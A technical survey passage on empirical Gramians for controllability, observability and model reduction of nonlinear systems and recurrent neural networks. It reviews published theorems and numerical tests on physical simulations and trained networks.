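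The converse fails, so a zero eigenvalue does not prove that a direction has no effect on the output. If a single unit's state halves at each step and the output is $h^3$, every starting state gives a different output, but the derivative at $h_0 = 0$ is zero and so is the Gramian's limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$. If the output is $h^2$ instead, the two-sided Gramian at zero vanishes for every $\varepsilon$ because starting at $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ gives the same output, even though any nonzero start gives a different output from a start at zero.

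The words "at least one input sequence" matter for networks with gates. In Powel and Morgansen's example, a vehicle's state is its position, heading and speed, and its output is its position. When the vehicle is at rest, its heading doesn't affect the output, so the smallest singular value of the Gramian is zero. With a constant acceleration of 1, the smallest singular value is 2.44. In a gated network, a stored value may likewise affect the output only after some symbol opens a gate. Runs without that symbol give an eigenvalue of zero for a direction that is observable under other inputs.

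### How small the perturbation has to be

No simulation uses an infinitely small perturbation, so Powel and Morgansen also bound the difference between the computed matrix and its limit. Over $N$ steps, their condition for weak observability becomes

$$\lambda_{\min}(\hat Q_\varepsilon) > N\,\max_t\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon^2}{3}\,\|J_t\|\,\Gamma_t + \frac{n\,\varepsilon^4}{36}\,\Gamma_t^2\right),$$

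where $\Gamma_t$ is the largest third derivative of the output along any coordinate, within $\varepsilon$ of $h_0$. The right-hand side is the most by which the error term $\varepsilon^2 y'''/6$ can shift any eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue exceeds it, the limit cannot have an eigenvalue of zero.

For the accelerating vehicle, the value of 2.44 passes because it exceeds the bound of 1.68. For a linear oscillator, the exact bound would be zero, but numerical error raises it to $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is still far below the smallest singular value of about 4.7. Powel and Morgansen had to estimate the derivatives by finite differences, and they concede that a bound computed this way is a heuristic, not a rigorous proof.

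The condition is conservative, as the two-unit tanh network from the earlier sections shows. Over 20 steps from rest, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.007, and the condition holds only for perturbations below about 0.018. At a perturbation of 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue is still about 0.006, but the bound is above 5, so the test is inconclusive even though the network is observable. The eigenvalue is small because unit 2 has a weak readout, and the bound is large because unit 1's response is curved. A network with hundreds of units has more directions with weak readouts, and the factor $\sqrt n$ raises the bound further. For the condition to hold in such a network, the perturbations would probably have to be so small that rounding errors dominate the differences between runs.

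### Condon and Ivanov's objections and their replacement

Condon and Ivanov first published their criticism of the original construction in 2004. Besides the mismatch in systems that change over time, they object to how it treats bilinear systems, in which the input multiplies the state. Bilinear systems are a good test because their impulse response has an exact formula. They show that the resulting controllability Gramian doesn't match the established Gramians for bilinear systems and misses some of the directions in which inputs can move the state.

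For example, suppose that unit 1 stores the latest input, $h_1(t+1) = u(t)$, and unit 2 multiplies it by the next one, $h_2(t+1) = h_1(t)u(t)$. If the network starts at zero and receives a single pulse, unit 1 is still at zero when the pulse arrives, and the input is back at zero by the time unit 1 has stored it. Unit 2 therefore stays at zero, whatever the size or sign of the pulse, but two consecutive pulses of size $c$ move it to $c^2$. Single pulses from rest cannot reveal any direction that depends on a combination of inputs at different times, and gated networks exist largely to compute such combinations.

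Condon and Ivanov's replacement starts from the matrix that carries a starting state forward in a linear system. For a nonlinear system they average it over runs without input:

$$\langle\Theta(t)\rangle = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_m}\,h^{ilm}(t)\,e_i^\top T_l^\top,$$

where $h^{ilm}$ is the run that starts at $c_m T_l e_i$. The same average with outputs in place of states gives a matrix $z(t)$, and the new observability Gramian is $\int_0^\infty z(t)^\top z(t)\,dt$. The original construction squares each run and then averages, whereas this one averages and then squares. With one scale and with the identity and its negative as rotations, it is exactly the two-sided Gramian, so Powel and Morgansen's theorem covers it.

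The new controllability Gramian is harder to compute:

$$\tilde P = \int_0^\infty \langle\Theta(-\tau)\rangle^{-1} B B^\top \langle\Theta(-\tau)\rangle^{-\top}\,d\tau.$$

The negative times require running the system backwards, and the averaged matrix has to be invertible throughout. Recurrent networks rarely allow this. To run $h(t+1) = \tanh(0.9h(t))$ backwards, we apply the inverse of tanh and divide by 0.9. Starting from a state of 0.1, the sixteenth backward step gives 1.31, which is outside tanh's range, so a seventeenth step is impossible. The formula also assumes that the input adds to the state's rate of change through a matrix that doesn't depend on the state, which rules out gates.

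Condon and Ivanov tested both constructions by reducing a simulated 30-node circuit to three state variables. The error was $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ with their Gramians and $7.5 \times 10^{-2}$ with the original ones. These errors aren't directly comparable, because they measured the first against the circuit itself and the second against a 930-variable bilinear approximation, which already differed from the circuit by $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$. The new method is probably better on this circuit, but it is unclear from these figures by how much.

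### Gramians along a trajectory

A recurrent network at work is seldom near a fixed point, so theorems about trajectories are more relevant. Kawano and Scherpen (2019), in *Empirical Differential Gramians for Nonlinear Model Reduction*, start from one run of the system and study the equations that small deviations from it obey. These equations are linear but change over time. Let $\Phi_t$ be the product of the state Jacobians along the first $t$ steps of the run and $C_t$ the Jacobian of the readout at step $t$. In discrete time, their two "differential Gramians" are

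$$\sum_t \Phi_t B B^\top \Phi_t^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \Phi_t^\top C_t^\top C_t \Phi_t.$$

The second matrix is the limit of the two-sided Gramian along that run. It is also a sum of outer products of output gradients, which links it to methods based on gradient covariance. Kawano and Scherpen approximate both matrices from one unperturbed run, one run for each input and one run for each state variable. A network with 256 units and 3 inputs therefore needs 260 runs per trajectory. Their method uses one-sided differences, so it needs smaller perturbations than the two-sided method for the same accuracy.

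Their pulse method requires $B$ to be constant. In a tanh network the input sits inside the tanh, so its effect depends on the state. But if we take the state to be the value $z$ before the tanh, the network becomes

$$z(t+1) = A\tanh(z(t)) + Bu(t),$$

which computes the same outputs and has a constant $B$. This works for a simple recurrent network. In an LSTM or GRU, the input also controls the gates, and no such substitution is available in general.

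The first matrix is computed by following one early pulse forward, the same mismatch that Condon and Ivanov found in systems that change over time. Because of this mismatch, its eigenvalues lack the energy interpretation that makes the linear controllability Gramian useful. Kawano and Scherpen acknowledge the mismatch and use this version because it needs only forward runs.

Kawano and Scherpen prove two results for runs without input. If the first matrix is positive definite from every starting state and over every part of the time interval, inputs can move the system into an open region of states, not just along a curve or surface. If the second matrix is positive definite in the same sense, the system is locally observable, and the converse also holds under a regularity condition. They add that a full test of reachability may require the first matrix for many base inputs, possibly infinitely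 many. In the two-unit product network, for example, the first matrix for a run without input shows no effect on unit 2, but a small pulse added to a constant input of 1 moves unit 2.

Kazma and Taha (2024) prove in *Observability for Nonlinear Systems* that, for discrete-time systems without inputs, the empirical observability Gramian agrees with the one built from Jacobians when the perturbations are small. The Jacobian version is faster to compute because one run supplies all the Jacobians, while the empirical matrix takes two runs per state variable. In a simulated combustion network with 53 chemical species, the Jacobian version took about half a second and the empirical one nearly two minutes. For a trained network, automatic differentiation supplies the Jacobians. In their results, the two matrices have the same pattern, but their entries differ by a factor of about a million. Kazma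 and Taha attribute this to scaling, which the theorem does not explain.

Kazma and Taha also connect the Gramian to Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink exponentially. When the output is the whole state, they equate the logarithm of the Gramian's determinant with $2N$ times the sum of the exponents. The proof keeps only the last term of the sum over time, which is reasonable only if disturbances grow. For a single unit that multiplies its state by 1.2 at each step, the logarithm is 8.1 and the other side is 7.3 after 20 steps, and the gap stays at about 0.8 in longer runs. If the factor is 0.9, the two sides are 1.6 and −4.2 after 20 steps, and in longer runs the first settles at 1.7 while the second falls without limit. The relation therefore fails for networks in which disturbances die out, including any network that returns to rest after one.

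Another theorem in the same paper cannot be correct as stated. It treats a largest eigenvalue below $2N$ as sufficient for observability, but a network with a readout of zero would meet that condition and be unobservable.

*Minimum-Energy Control For Control-Affine Systems* (2026) derives exact Gramians by writing the solution of a nonlinear system as an integral over its past inputs, much as in the linear case. The matrix inside the integral depends on the trajectory, which depends on the input, so each Gramian applies to only one input and not to the system as a whole.

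### A controllability Gramian from noise

Kashima takes a different route and keeps the energy interpretation. For a linear system that starts at zero, the least input energy for reaching $h$ is $E_{\text{in}}(h) = h^\top P^{-1}h$. If we give each state the weight $e^{-E_{\text{in}}(h)/2}$ and scale the weights so that they add up to 1, the result is a normal distribution with covariance $P$. A nonlinear system also has a least energy for every state, so the same weighting defines a matrix:

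$$G = \int \phi(h)\,hh^\top\,dh, \qquad \phi(h) = \frac{e^{-E_{\text{in}}(h)/2}}{\int e^{-E_{\text{in}}(h')/2}\,dh'}.$$

States that take little energy to reach get the most weight, and unreachable states, which would take infinite energy, get none. The leading eigenvector is the direction in which inputs can move the state furthest with low average energy.

Computing $E_{\text{in}}$ for a nonlinear system is impractical, so Kashima adds white noise with variance $s^2$ to the input channel and replaces the least energy with the least expected energy under that noise, divided by $s^2$. Kashima proves that the weights $\phi$ then equal the probability density of the state when noise is the only input. The matrix is therefore $\langle h(\tau)h(\tau)^\top\rangle$, the average outer product of the noise-driven states at time $\tau$. An analyst can estimate it by running the system many times with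 random inputs and recording the state at time $\tau$.

This gives some justification for applying principal component analysis to the hidden states of nonlinear systems, provided that the inputs are white noise, which sentences and sensor readings are not. The proof also assumes continuous time and inputs that affect the rate of change linearly, so it doesn't cover discrete-time networks, although the simulation is just as easy to run on them.

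Because noise arrives at every step, the method can detect combinations of inputs that single pulses miss. In the product network, noise with standard deviation $s$ gives unit 1 a mean square of $s^2$ and unit 2 a mean square of $s^4$. Dividing both by $s^2$, to make different noise levels comparable, leaves 1 and $s^2$. Unit 2 therefore seems one hundredth as important as unit 1 when $s = 0.1$, but four times as important when $s = 2$.

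Kashima found the same dependence in a simulation of four model neurons that share one input. Neurons 1 and 2 are strongly coupled, as are 3 and 4, but the link between the pairs is weak. At a noise standard deviation of 0.05, each pair synchronised and the two pairs stayed out of step for a long time. At 0.5, the noise quickly synchronised all four. The two leading eigenvectors changed accordingly. Under the theorem, one chooses a noise level instead of pulse sizes, but the noise level still needs to match the inputs the network actually receives.

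### When inputs can steer a recurrent network to any state

Eduardo Sontag and co-authors proved results about recurrent networks in particular. Sontag and Qiao, in *Further Results on Controllability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, study the continuous-time network

$$\dot h(t) = \tanh\big(Ah(t) + Bu(t)\big),$$

with tanh applied to each unit. A theorem that Sontag and Héctor Sussmann published in 1997 gives a surprisingly weak condition for inputs to steer this network from any state to any other. No row of $B$ may be zero, and no two rows may be equal or exact opposites. The recurrent weights $A$ can be anything. With one input, it is enough that every unit's input weight is nonzero and that all of them differ in size.

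If $A = 0$ and $B = (1, 2)^\top$, a linear network with one input can only move along the line through $(1, 2)$. The tanh network can reach any point in the plane because saturation changes the ratio between the two units' speeds. A small input moves unit 2 almost twice as fast as unit 1, but a large one moves both at nearly the same speed. Holding the input at 1 for 3.64 units of time and then at −0.1 for 17.8 increases unit 1 by about 1 and returns unit 2 to about where it began. The Gramian for small pulses around zero has rank one here, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that this movement is impossible.

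Sontag and Qiao show that the condition on $B$ is also necessary for a stronger property, namely that inputs can steer the network between any two nearby states without moving it far from them. For the related network $\dot h = A\tanh(h) + Bu$, they prove that inputs can reach every state if $B$ meets the same condition and the matrix $[A, B]$ has rank $n$.

When $B$ fails the condition, controllability depends on the recurrent weights. Sontag and Qiao solve this case only for two units and one input. If both units have the same input weight and each feeds back only to itself, the network is controllable exactly when the two feedback weights differ. If the weights are equal, units that start in the same state stay in the same state. If the input reaches unit 1 only through unit 2, the weight from unit 2 has to be nonzero and at least as large in absolute value as unit 1's feedback weight.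 Otherwise unit 1 can reach a level from which its own feedback outweighs any signal from unit 2.

These theorems allow inputs of any size and duration, and they omit the leak that makes a unit decay towards rest. Tamekue, Chen and Ching (2024), in *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs*, note that earlier work on leaky networks covered only the case where a separate input drives every unit. Their model has a leak and allows any $B$. They find that over a short time, constant inputs can reach, to a first approximation, only a flat set of states with as many dimensions as the rank of $B$. For a network with 256 units and 3 inputs, this set has at most three dimensions. Reaching states outside it requires inputs that change over time.

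### Rank and the size of the eigenvalues

Nearly every trained network probably meets the condition on $B$, because training starts from random weights and gradient descent is unlikely to make two units' input weights exactly equal or exactly zero unless someone prunes the network or ties its weights. Albertini and Sontag's test for observability is similarly easy to pass. If almost every network passes, the tests do little to distinguish one network from another, and an analyst who wants to know which directions matter has to look at the sizes of the eigenvalues.

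The tanh network with $A = 0$ illustrates the difference. The manoeuvre that moves unit 1 alone uses an input energy of about 3.8, while moving the state to roughly $(1, 2)$ in the same time takes about 0.05. Both movements are possible, but the first uses about eighty times as much energy.

Powel and Morgansen relate the observability Gramian to the Fisher information, which limits how accurately anyone can estimate the starting state from noisy outputs. If every output has independent noise of variance $r$, an unbiased estimate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a variance of at least $r/\lambda$. The observability Gramian of the linear two-unit network has eigenvalues of 5.27 and 0.007. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest possible standard errors are 0.04 along the first direction and 1.2 along the second. Although the Gramian has full rank, an error of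 1.2 would be too large to usefully estimate a value between −1 and 1 along the second direction.

Engineers who place sensors face the same situation. *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* proves that a single sensor makes the modelled beam "technically" observable. The paper therefore compares locations using the ratio of the Gramian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, plus five times the reciprocal of the smallest. The weight of five was an empirical choice.

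The eigenvalues of each Gramian depend on the coordinates, so they can be compared only after the analyst fixes a scale for each unit or combines both Gramians.

### No general error bound, and no guarantee across basins

None of the theorems above gives nonlinear networks an error bound like the one for balanced truncation of linear systems. A reduced network may still work well. If we keep the tanh in the two-unit network but restrict its state to the leading balanced direction of the linear version, a constant input of 1 gives an output of 0.576, compared with 0.591 for the full network. The error of 0.015 is well within the linear bound of 0.124, but no theorem guarantees that the nonlinear network's error will stay within that bound.

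A simple argument gives an error bound when the full network shrinks all differences between states. Suppose one step of the full network multiplies any difference by at most $\rho < 1$, and one step of the reduced network always lands within $e$ of where the full network would go from the same state. Then the states of the two networks stay within $e/(1-\rho)$ of each other once any initial difference has faded. Applied to each unit of the example separately, this limits the output error to 0.40, about 26 times the actual error. The argument also requires a value of $e$ that holds for every input of interest, which neither Gramian provides. In a network that holds information for a long time, $\rho$ is either close to 1, which makes the bound very large, or above 1, in which case the bound doesn't exist.

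Networks with several resting states can violate any bound based on local Gramians. The stored bit of the previous section flips when a pulse exceeds about 1.915. If a second unit adds 0.01 to the bit's input, a pulse of 1.91 flips the bit. Removing the second unit prevents this flip and changes the final output by about 1.9. Making the second unit's contribution smaller narrows the range of pulses for which this happens but does not reduce the error for those pulses.

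The theorems avoid this problem because they are local. Powel and Morgansen's theorem applies in a neighbourhood of one state, Condon and Ivanov assume that no run leaves its basin of attraction (the set of states that settle at the same resting state), and Kawano and Scherpen's reduced model depends on the trajectory. Kawano and Scherpen suggest averaging the Gramians over many trajectories, or training a neural network to interpolate between the local changes of coordinates. They note that building a model accurate on all trajectories essentially requires solving nonlinear partial differential equations. Kashima's matrix includes runs that cross between basins, but it averages them with all the others, and there is no accompanying bound on the error of a reduced model.

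## Tests on simulated physical systems

There is no general error bound for nonlinear systems, so engineers can only judge how good a reduced model is by running it alongside the full one. They have done this on simulated machines, power grids and fluids, but none of the systems in this section is a trained network.

The earliest example was the nonlinear mechanical system that Lall, Marsden and Glavaski reduced in *Empirical Model Reduction of Controlled Nonlinear Systems* and in *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction*. Their method needs only standard matrix computations and gives a reduced model that is itself nonlinear and has inputs and outputs suitable for control. Kawano and Scherpen demonstrated their differential Gramians on a circuit of resistors and inductors. Such examples show that a method works, but judging whether it works better than another requires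 testing both on the same system.

### A power grid and its linearised rival

Qi and colleagues simulated two connected power grids. They modelled the first grid, which had 16 generators, in detail. The second, with 50 generators and 114 state variables, mattered only for its influence on the first, so they reduced it. Three lines joined the grids, which gave the second grid six inputs (the voltage and phase angle at three points in the first grid) and six outputs (the same quantities on its own side). They applied step changes of four sizes in both directions, which by the usual count takes 48 runs for controllability and 912 for observability. They kept nine variables, one for each eigenvalue above $10^{-5}$ of the product of the two resulting matrices.

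The test tracked the response to a short circuit in the first grid over 15 seconds. The comparison method was balanced truncation of a linearised model, also with nine variables. The table gives root-mean-square differences from an unreduced simulation with the same two-part layout.

| Quantity | Empirical | Linearised |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor angle, first grid | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Rotor speed, first grid | 0.0019 | 0.056 |
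| Regulator voltage, first grid | 0.0060 | 0.023 |
| Phase angle at the connections, second grid | 0.062 | 0.21 |
| Voltage at the connections, second grid | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |

The empirical method did better in every row except the last, which is one of the reduced grid's two kinds of output. Qi and colleagues also compared both models with a simulation of the whole grid, without splitting it. The empirical method's error in rotor speed was then 0.023, twelve times larger, so most of that error came from splitting the grid rather than from the reduction.

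Qi and colleagues could not simulate the rival model, a reduced linearised one, when they used the usual balancing routine. They instead balanced it with their own routine, which can handle uncontrollable or unobservable directions.

These numbers alone don't show that empirical Gramians are better, because both the rival's Gramians and the reduced model run in its test came from linearised equations. Linearising the reduced model can matter a lot. In the two-unit tanh network, a direction chosen by linear Gramians gave an output within 0.015 of the full network's, because the reduced model kept the tanh. Without the tanh, the error would have been about 0.5. A cleaner test would reduce the nonlinear grid model twice, once with each pair of Gramians.

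Singh and Hahn, in *On the Use of Empirical Gramians for Controllability and Observability Analysis*, find that empirical Gramians can represent a nonlinear system more accurately over an operating region than linear Gramians can. This supports using empirical Gramians to analyse a system, but it does not show how much more accurate they make a reduced model.

Reducing the second grid's model from 114 variables to nine cut the simulation time from 10.57 to 2.14 seconds, about a factor of five. The reduced model still has to expand its nine variables to 114 and evaluate the original equations at every step. Similarly, compressing a recurrent network's 256 tanh units to 20 directions reduces the recurrent multiplications per step from 65,536 to 10,240, but each step still requires all 256 tanh evaluations.

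### Ten methods on a heat-flow model

Himpe ran a broader test in *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms*. The system was a simulated square plate with 7,488 state variables, heated at the left edge. Its four outputs were the average temperatures of four circular regions. The model is linear, so one perturbation size was enough. Himpe computed the Gramians from impulse responses, applying impulses to the transposed system instead of perturbing the starting states. The test inputs were random.

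For each method Himpe built reduced models with 1 to 50 variables and condensed their errors into one score. The score is roughly the average of $\log_{10}$ of the relative error, divided by −16, the limit of double-precision arithmetic. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical error of about one part in ten million. These are the scores for total squared output error when the Gramians are the controllability and observability pair, or one of them:

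| Directions kept | Score | Unstable models out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading directions of both Gramians, merged | 0.44 | 0 |
| Balanced directions, ranked by contribution to the impulse response | 0.42 | 25 |
| Leading directions of the controllability Gramian alone | 0.41 | 0 |
| Balanced truncation | 0.37 | 25 |
| Leading directions of each Gramian, used as a mismatched pair | 0.32 | 37 |
| Leading directions of the observability Gramian alone | 0.29 | 0 |

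Balanced truncation, the method with the best theory, came fourth. The theory guarantees stable reduced models if the Gramians are exact, but Himpe used low-rank approximations and a balancing routine that did not preserve this guarantee, so half the models were unstable. The state of a reduced tanh network cannot grow without limit, so a similar fault would more likely appear as an oscillation or a false resting state.

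The versions built on the non-symmetric cross Gramian mostly scored lower, which Himpe attributes to the summing of outputs that this matrix requires. The exception was balanced truncation, which scored 0.39 with the non-symmetric cross Gramian.

Himpe then let the plate's conductivity vary and averaged the Gramians over three values when one parameter controlled all four regions, and over twelve when each region had its own. Scores generally fell, because the average Gramian fits each setting only approximately. Averaging over conductivities is the closest these tests come to averaging over the operating points of a recurrent network.

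The controllability Gramian alone, which amounts to principal component analysis of the impulse responses, did almost as well as any other method. Heat flow is probably an easy case for it, because diffusion smooths disturbances away, so a direction along which the state barely varies now is unlikely to matter later.

### Balancing states against gradients

Ranking directions by variance works less well for fluid jets. A small disturbance near the nozzle grows as it travels downstream, so the ranking discards the directions that determine what happens next. In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) present CoBRAS, a method designed for such systems that uses derivatives of the model instead of perturbed runs.

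The method starts from states $h$ sampled along typical runs. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the present output and the next $L$ outputs with respect to $h$, with the later inputs held fixed. CoBRAS uses two averages over the samples,

$$W_h = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top], \qquad W_g = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J].$$

$W_h$ measures how far the state moves along each direction, and $W_g$ measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs. In a linear network, $W_h$ equals the controllability Gramian if the inputs have been unit-variance white noise for a long time, and $W_g$ is the first $L+1$ terms of the observability Gramian. In a nonlinear network, the two-sided empirical observability Gramian, averaged over the sampled states, approaches $W_g$ as the perturbations shrink. Both matrices transform as the Gramians do under a change of coordinates, so balanced truncation works on them unchanged.

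A fluid simulation is too large for matrices of this size, but the method never has to build them. The sampled states, divided by the square root of their number, form the columns of a matrix $X$, and gradients scaled in the same way form the columns of $Y$. The singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$ then gives the reduced state

$$z = \Sigma_r^{-1/2}U_r^\top Y^\top h,$$

where $r$ is the number of directions kept.

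$J$ has one row for every output at every step, so computing all the rows would take many backward passes. Otto and colleagues instead draw a random vector $\xi$ with mean zero and identity covariance, and compute the gradient $g$ of the single number $\xi^\top F$, where $F$ stacks all the outputs. The average of $gg^\top$ is $W_g$. Computing each gradient takes about as much compute as simulating the same stretch of time.

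If the states and later inputs are jointly normal, the best possible prediction of the outputs from $z$ and those inputs has a mean squared error of at most $\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values in $\Sigma$. The discarded directions could therefore have reduced the error by at most this amount. The bound doesn't cover errors from the reduced model's own dynamics, which can build up from step to step. It also assumes normality, and the hidden states of a tanh network that stores bits are far from normal.

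Otto and colleagues first tried CoBRAS on a system with three state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 20x_1x_3 + u, \quad \dot x_2 = -2x_2 + 20x_2x_3 + u, \quad \dot x_3 = -5x_3 + u,$$

with output $x_1+x_2+x_3$. They built two-variable models from two runs without input, started at $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and tested them on 100 runs whose three starting values were equal and lay between 0 and 1. CoBRAS was about as accurate as TrOOP, an optimiser that adjusts the reduction to minimise the error on the training runs directly.

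This system is hard to reduce because the variable that looks least important, $x_3$, strongly affects the output. From $(1,1,1)$, $x_3$ only decays while $x_1$ climbs to about 25, so a choice based on variance would drop $x_3$. Linearising at rest leads to the same choice, because after 0.6 units of time a small change in $x_3$ has shrunk to 5 per cent of its size in the output, compared with 55 per cent for $x_1$. But along the run from $(1,1,1)$, the derivative of the output at that time is about 145 with respect to the starting value of $x_3$ and 25 with respect to that of $x_1$.

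Detecting $x_3$ depends more on the operating point than on the use of gradients. Small perturbed runs along the same trajectory would also detect it. Perturbing one variable at a time from rest would miss it at any perturbation size, because the terms that $x_3$ multiplies are zero when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero.

The second test was a simulated jet with 100,000 state variables. The training data were 12 runs after impulses of sizes between −0.10 and 0.10, and the test data were 25 runs with random sizes in the same range. The main comparison used 40-variable models, which took about half a second per run where the full simulation took 180. Otto and colleagues present the errors as curves over time, and the order of the methods depends on what the curves measure:

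- Principal component analysis reconstructed the recorded flow best at nearly all times, but its model failed to predict the growth of the disturbance.
- Balancing around the resting flow captured the early growth, and then the model blew up as the nonlinear terms became important.
- CoBRAS captured the early growth and stayed physically plausible, but its forecasts were accurate for only a short time. At some model sizes it, too, blew up on the larger disturbances.
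- TrOOP, started from the CoBRAS result, greatly reduced the later error. Started from the principal components, it got stuck at a worse solution.

A version of CoBRAS with nonlinear coordinates did better. Otto and colleagues fitted its reduced dynamics by regression, and a model with only 15 coordinates predicted the flow accurately even at late times in the strongest test run. Models built the same way on nonlinear principal components were no better than predicting no disturbance.

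The 120 backward passes for the jet took about as much computation as 4,800 time steps of simulation. Computing empirical Gramians with one perturbed run of the same length for each state variable would have taken 4 million time steps. That is presumably why this paper does not directly compare gradients with empirical Gramians on the jet.

### Backpropagation or perturbed runs

For a recurrent network, the backward pass of CoBRAS is ordinary backpropagation through time, which every training library provides. It can be used to compute the observability Gramian at every step of a long task sequence, with a horizon of $N$ steps. A backward pass from one output at step $t$ gives that output's gradient with respect to the state at step $t$ and at each of the $N-1$ steps before it. With $m$ outputs, $m$ passes from each step are therefore enough to compute every Gramian except those whose horizon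 runs past the end of the sequence. By comparison, perturbing each of $n$ units in both directions takes $2n$ runs from each step.

With 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, this takes 10 backward passes instead of 512 runs of the same length. The number of passes grows with the number of outputs and time steps. A larger hidden state makes each pass slower but doesn't increase the number of passes.

With 10,000 output words, perturbed runs instead need about a twentieth as many passes as backward passes do. The random combinations of outputs used in CoBRAS can restore the advantage of backward passes. If $\xi$ is normally distributed and covers all outputs and steps at once, 200 backward passes at one operating point estimate the output energy along any given direction with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Finding the leading directions can take fewer passes. If the outputs depend linearly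 on only 10 directions of the state, 10 random gradients almost always identify them. Perturbed runs cannot in general identify these directions until they have covered the whole state space.

Gradients are also exact for infinitesimal changes, so there is no perturbation size to choose and no rounding error from subtracting two nearly equal runs.

Gradients do not capture effects that depend on the size of the change. The one-bit memory from the earlier sections is an extreme case. Suppose it rests in its lower state and its output is $h$. The gradients predict that raising $h$ by 1 will produce an output energy of about 1.03, but this change flips the bit, and the energy over 20 steps is about 62. Gradients become large near the boundary between the two states, where a small difference doubles at each step, but an analyst will see this only if some of the sampled states lie close to the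 boundary. Saturation causes milder errors in the other direction, because gradients at rest overstate the effect of large changes.

Perturbed runs work even when derivatives are unhelpful or unavailable, as long as the analyst can set the network's state. If a network rounds its state to a few levels, its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the analyst can run a network but not see its weights, they cannot differentiate it directly.

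Gradients are better for mapping local sensitivity at many operating points in a network with few outputs, while perturbed runs are better for predicting what a sizeable intervention will do. An analyst can combine them by ranking directions by gradient, then perturbing the network along the top 20 at five realistic sizes with both signs, which takes 200 runs per operating point. The check should also include some low-ranked directions, since one of them may be the direction that flips a bit.

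The state covariance needs more care in a trained network than in a jet. Otto and colleagues measured the jet's state from its equilibrium, and in a trained network the analyst should similarly subtract the mean state before computing the covariance. Because $W_h$ mixes the effects of all inputs and starting states, it does not show which input drives a direction. The analyst can find this by perturbing the inputs one at a time.

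### From physical systems to trained networks

The failures in these tests apply to trained networks more readily than the successes do. One jet is enough to prove that low-variance directions can control what a system does next, and one heat model that a balanced model can be unstable in practice. Neither result depends on where the equations came from, so both are warnings for trained networks too.

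Nine variables out of 114 were enough for the power grid, and a few dozen out of 7,488 were enough for the plate. These successes depend on the systems, because diffusion, damping and strong coupling between neighbours remove most independent movement from a physical system before anyone reduces it. Training does not necessarily do the same to a network, which may use a few directions or spread its computation over hundreds. Measuring the network is the only way to find out how many it uses.

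The experimenters also chose the inputs, and they tested their models on disturbances much like those used to build them. The jet received impulses of the same kind and range for building and testing. Qi and colleagues set their perturbation sizes from 100 simulated short circuits and then tested on another short circuit. Himpe switched from impulses to random inputs for the test, but a linear system's impulse responses determine its response to every other input, so the switch was less demanding than it looks. A language model receives sentences that no experimenter designed, and rare ones may use directions in its state space that common ones don't. Testing on held-out real sequences, including some that are longer or rarer than the rest, would come closer to that situation.

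Physical systems also make errors easy to measure. A rotor angle that is off by 0.06 is slightly wrong, but the effect of the same error in a classifier's logits depends on how far apart they are. Changing each of the two highest logits by 0.06 doesn't affect the decision if they are 5 and 1, but can reverse it if they are 2.00 and 1.95.

Both the heat model and the jet return to rest by themselves. A network trained to remember something must not do so before it has used the memory, and none of these tests required a reduced model to hold information.

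## Measurements in trained recurrent networks

No published study appears to have applied the full perturbation scheme to the hidden state of a recurrent network trained on a task. A likely reason is that researchers who have the weights can get exact derivatives from a training library and have little need for the scheme, and those who have only recordings cannot set the hidden state, as the scheme requires. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the runs for a network of moderate size fit in one batch.

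The closest evidence comes from studies that measure only controllability or only observability, use derivatives instead of perturbations, or analyse a state that is not a layer of hidden units. The experimenters computed no Gramian in two of these studies, on a flip-flop memory and a navigation task, so relating their results to controllability and observability requires interpretation.

### How long an input stays in the state

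An early example is *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (2018), which decomposes the gradient of an LSTM's state with respect to its inputs. Let $G_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of the present state with respect to the input $k$ steps ago. In a linear network $G_k = A^{k-1}B$, so

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} G_k G_k^\top.$$

Each gradient $G_k$ supplies one term of the controllability Gramian. The left singular vectors of $G_k$ are the state directions that inputs from $k$ steps ago still affect. The right singular vectors are the input directions that affect them, and the singular values give the strength of the effect.

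Keeping the delays separate shows that the linear two-unit network of the earlier sections holds recent and older inputs in different directions. An input from one step ago moves the state almost along unit 2's axis, 84 degrees from unit 1's. An input from ten steps ago moves the state about 26 times less, in a direction 3 degrees from unit 1's axis. $P$ sums over the delays, and its leading eigenvector lies within 8 degrees of unit 2's axis, so that eigenvector describes mainly the recent inputs.

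In an LSTM the gradient depends on the sequence, so an analyst has to average over many positions. Averaging the products $G_kG_k^\top$ keeps effects of opposite sign that would cancel if the gradients were averaged first. Both averages describe only how very small changes to the input affect the state. They don't measure whether the readout uses that state, and a direction can preserve a word for fifty steps without the readout using it.

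### Control between two parts of a network

In *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation*, Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) computed controllability Gramians, which they call reachability Gramians, for a network with 128 units. They divided it into a "visual" area and a "cognitive" area of 64 units each. On each trial, the network received two of four possible colours and, after a delay, a cue indicating one of them. After a second delay, it had to report the cued colour. The visual area received all the inputs and the cognitive area produced all the outputs, so the two had to interact. The trained network solved every trial.

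The question was how easily each area could drive the other. For the visual area's influence on the cognitive one, the Gramian over the interval from $t_0$ to $t_1$ is

$$W = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \Phi(t_1,\tau)\,J_{CV}(\tau)\,J_{CV}(\tau)^\top\,\Phi(t_1,\tau)^\top\,d\tau.$$

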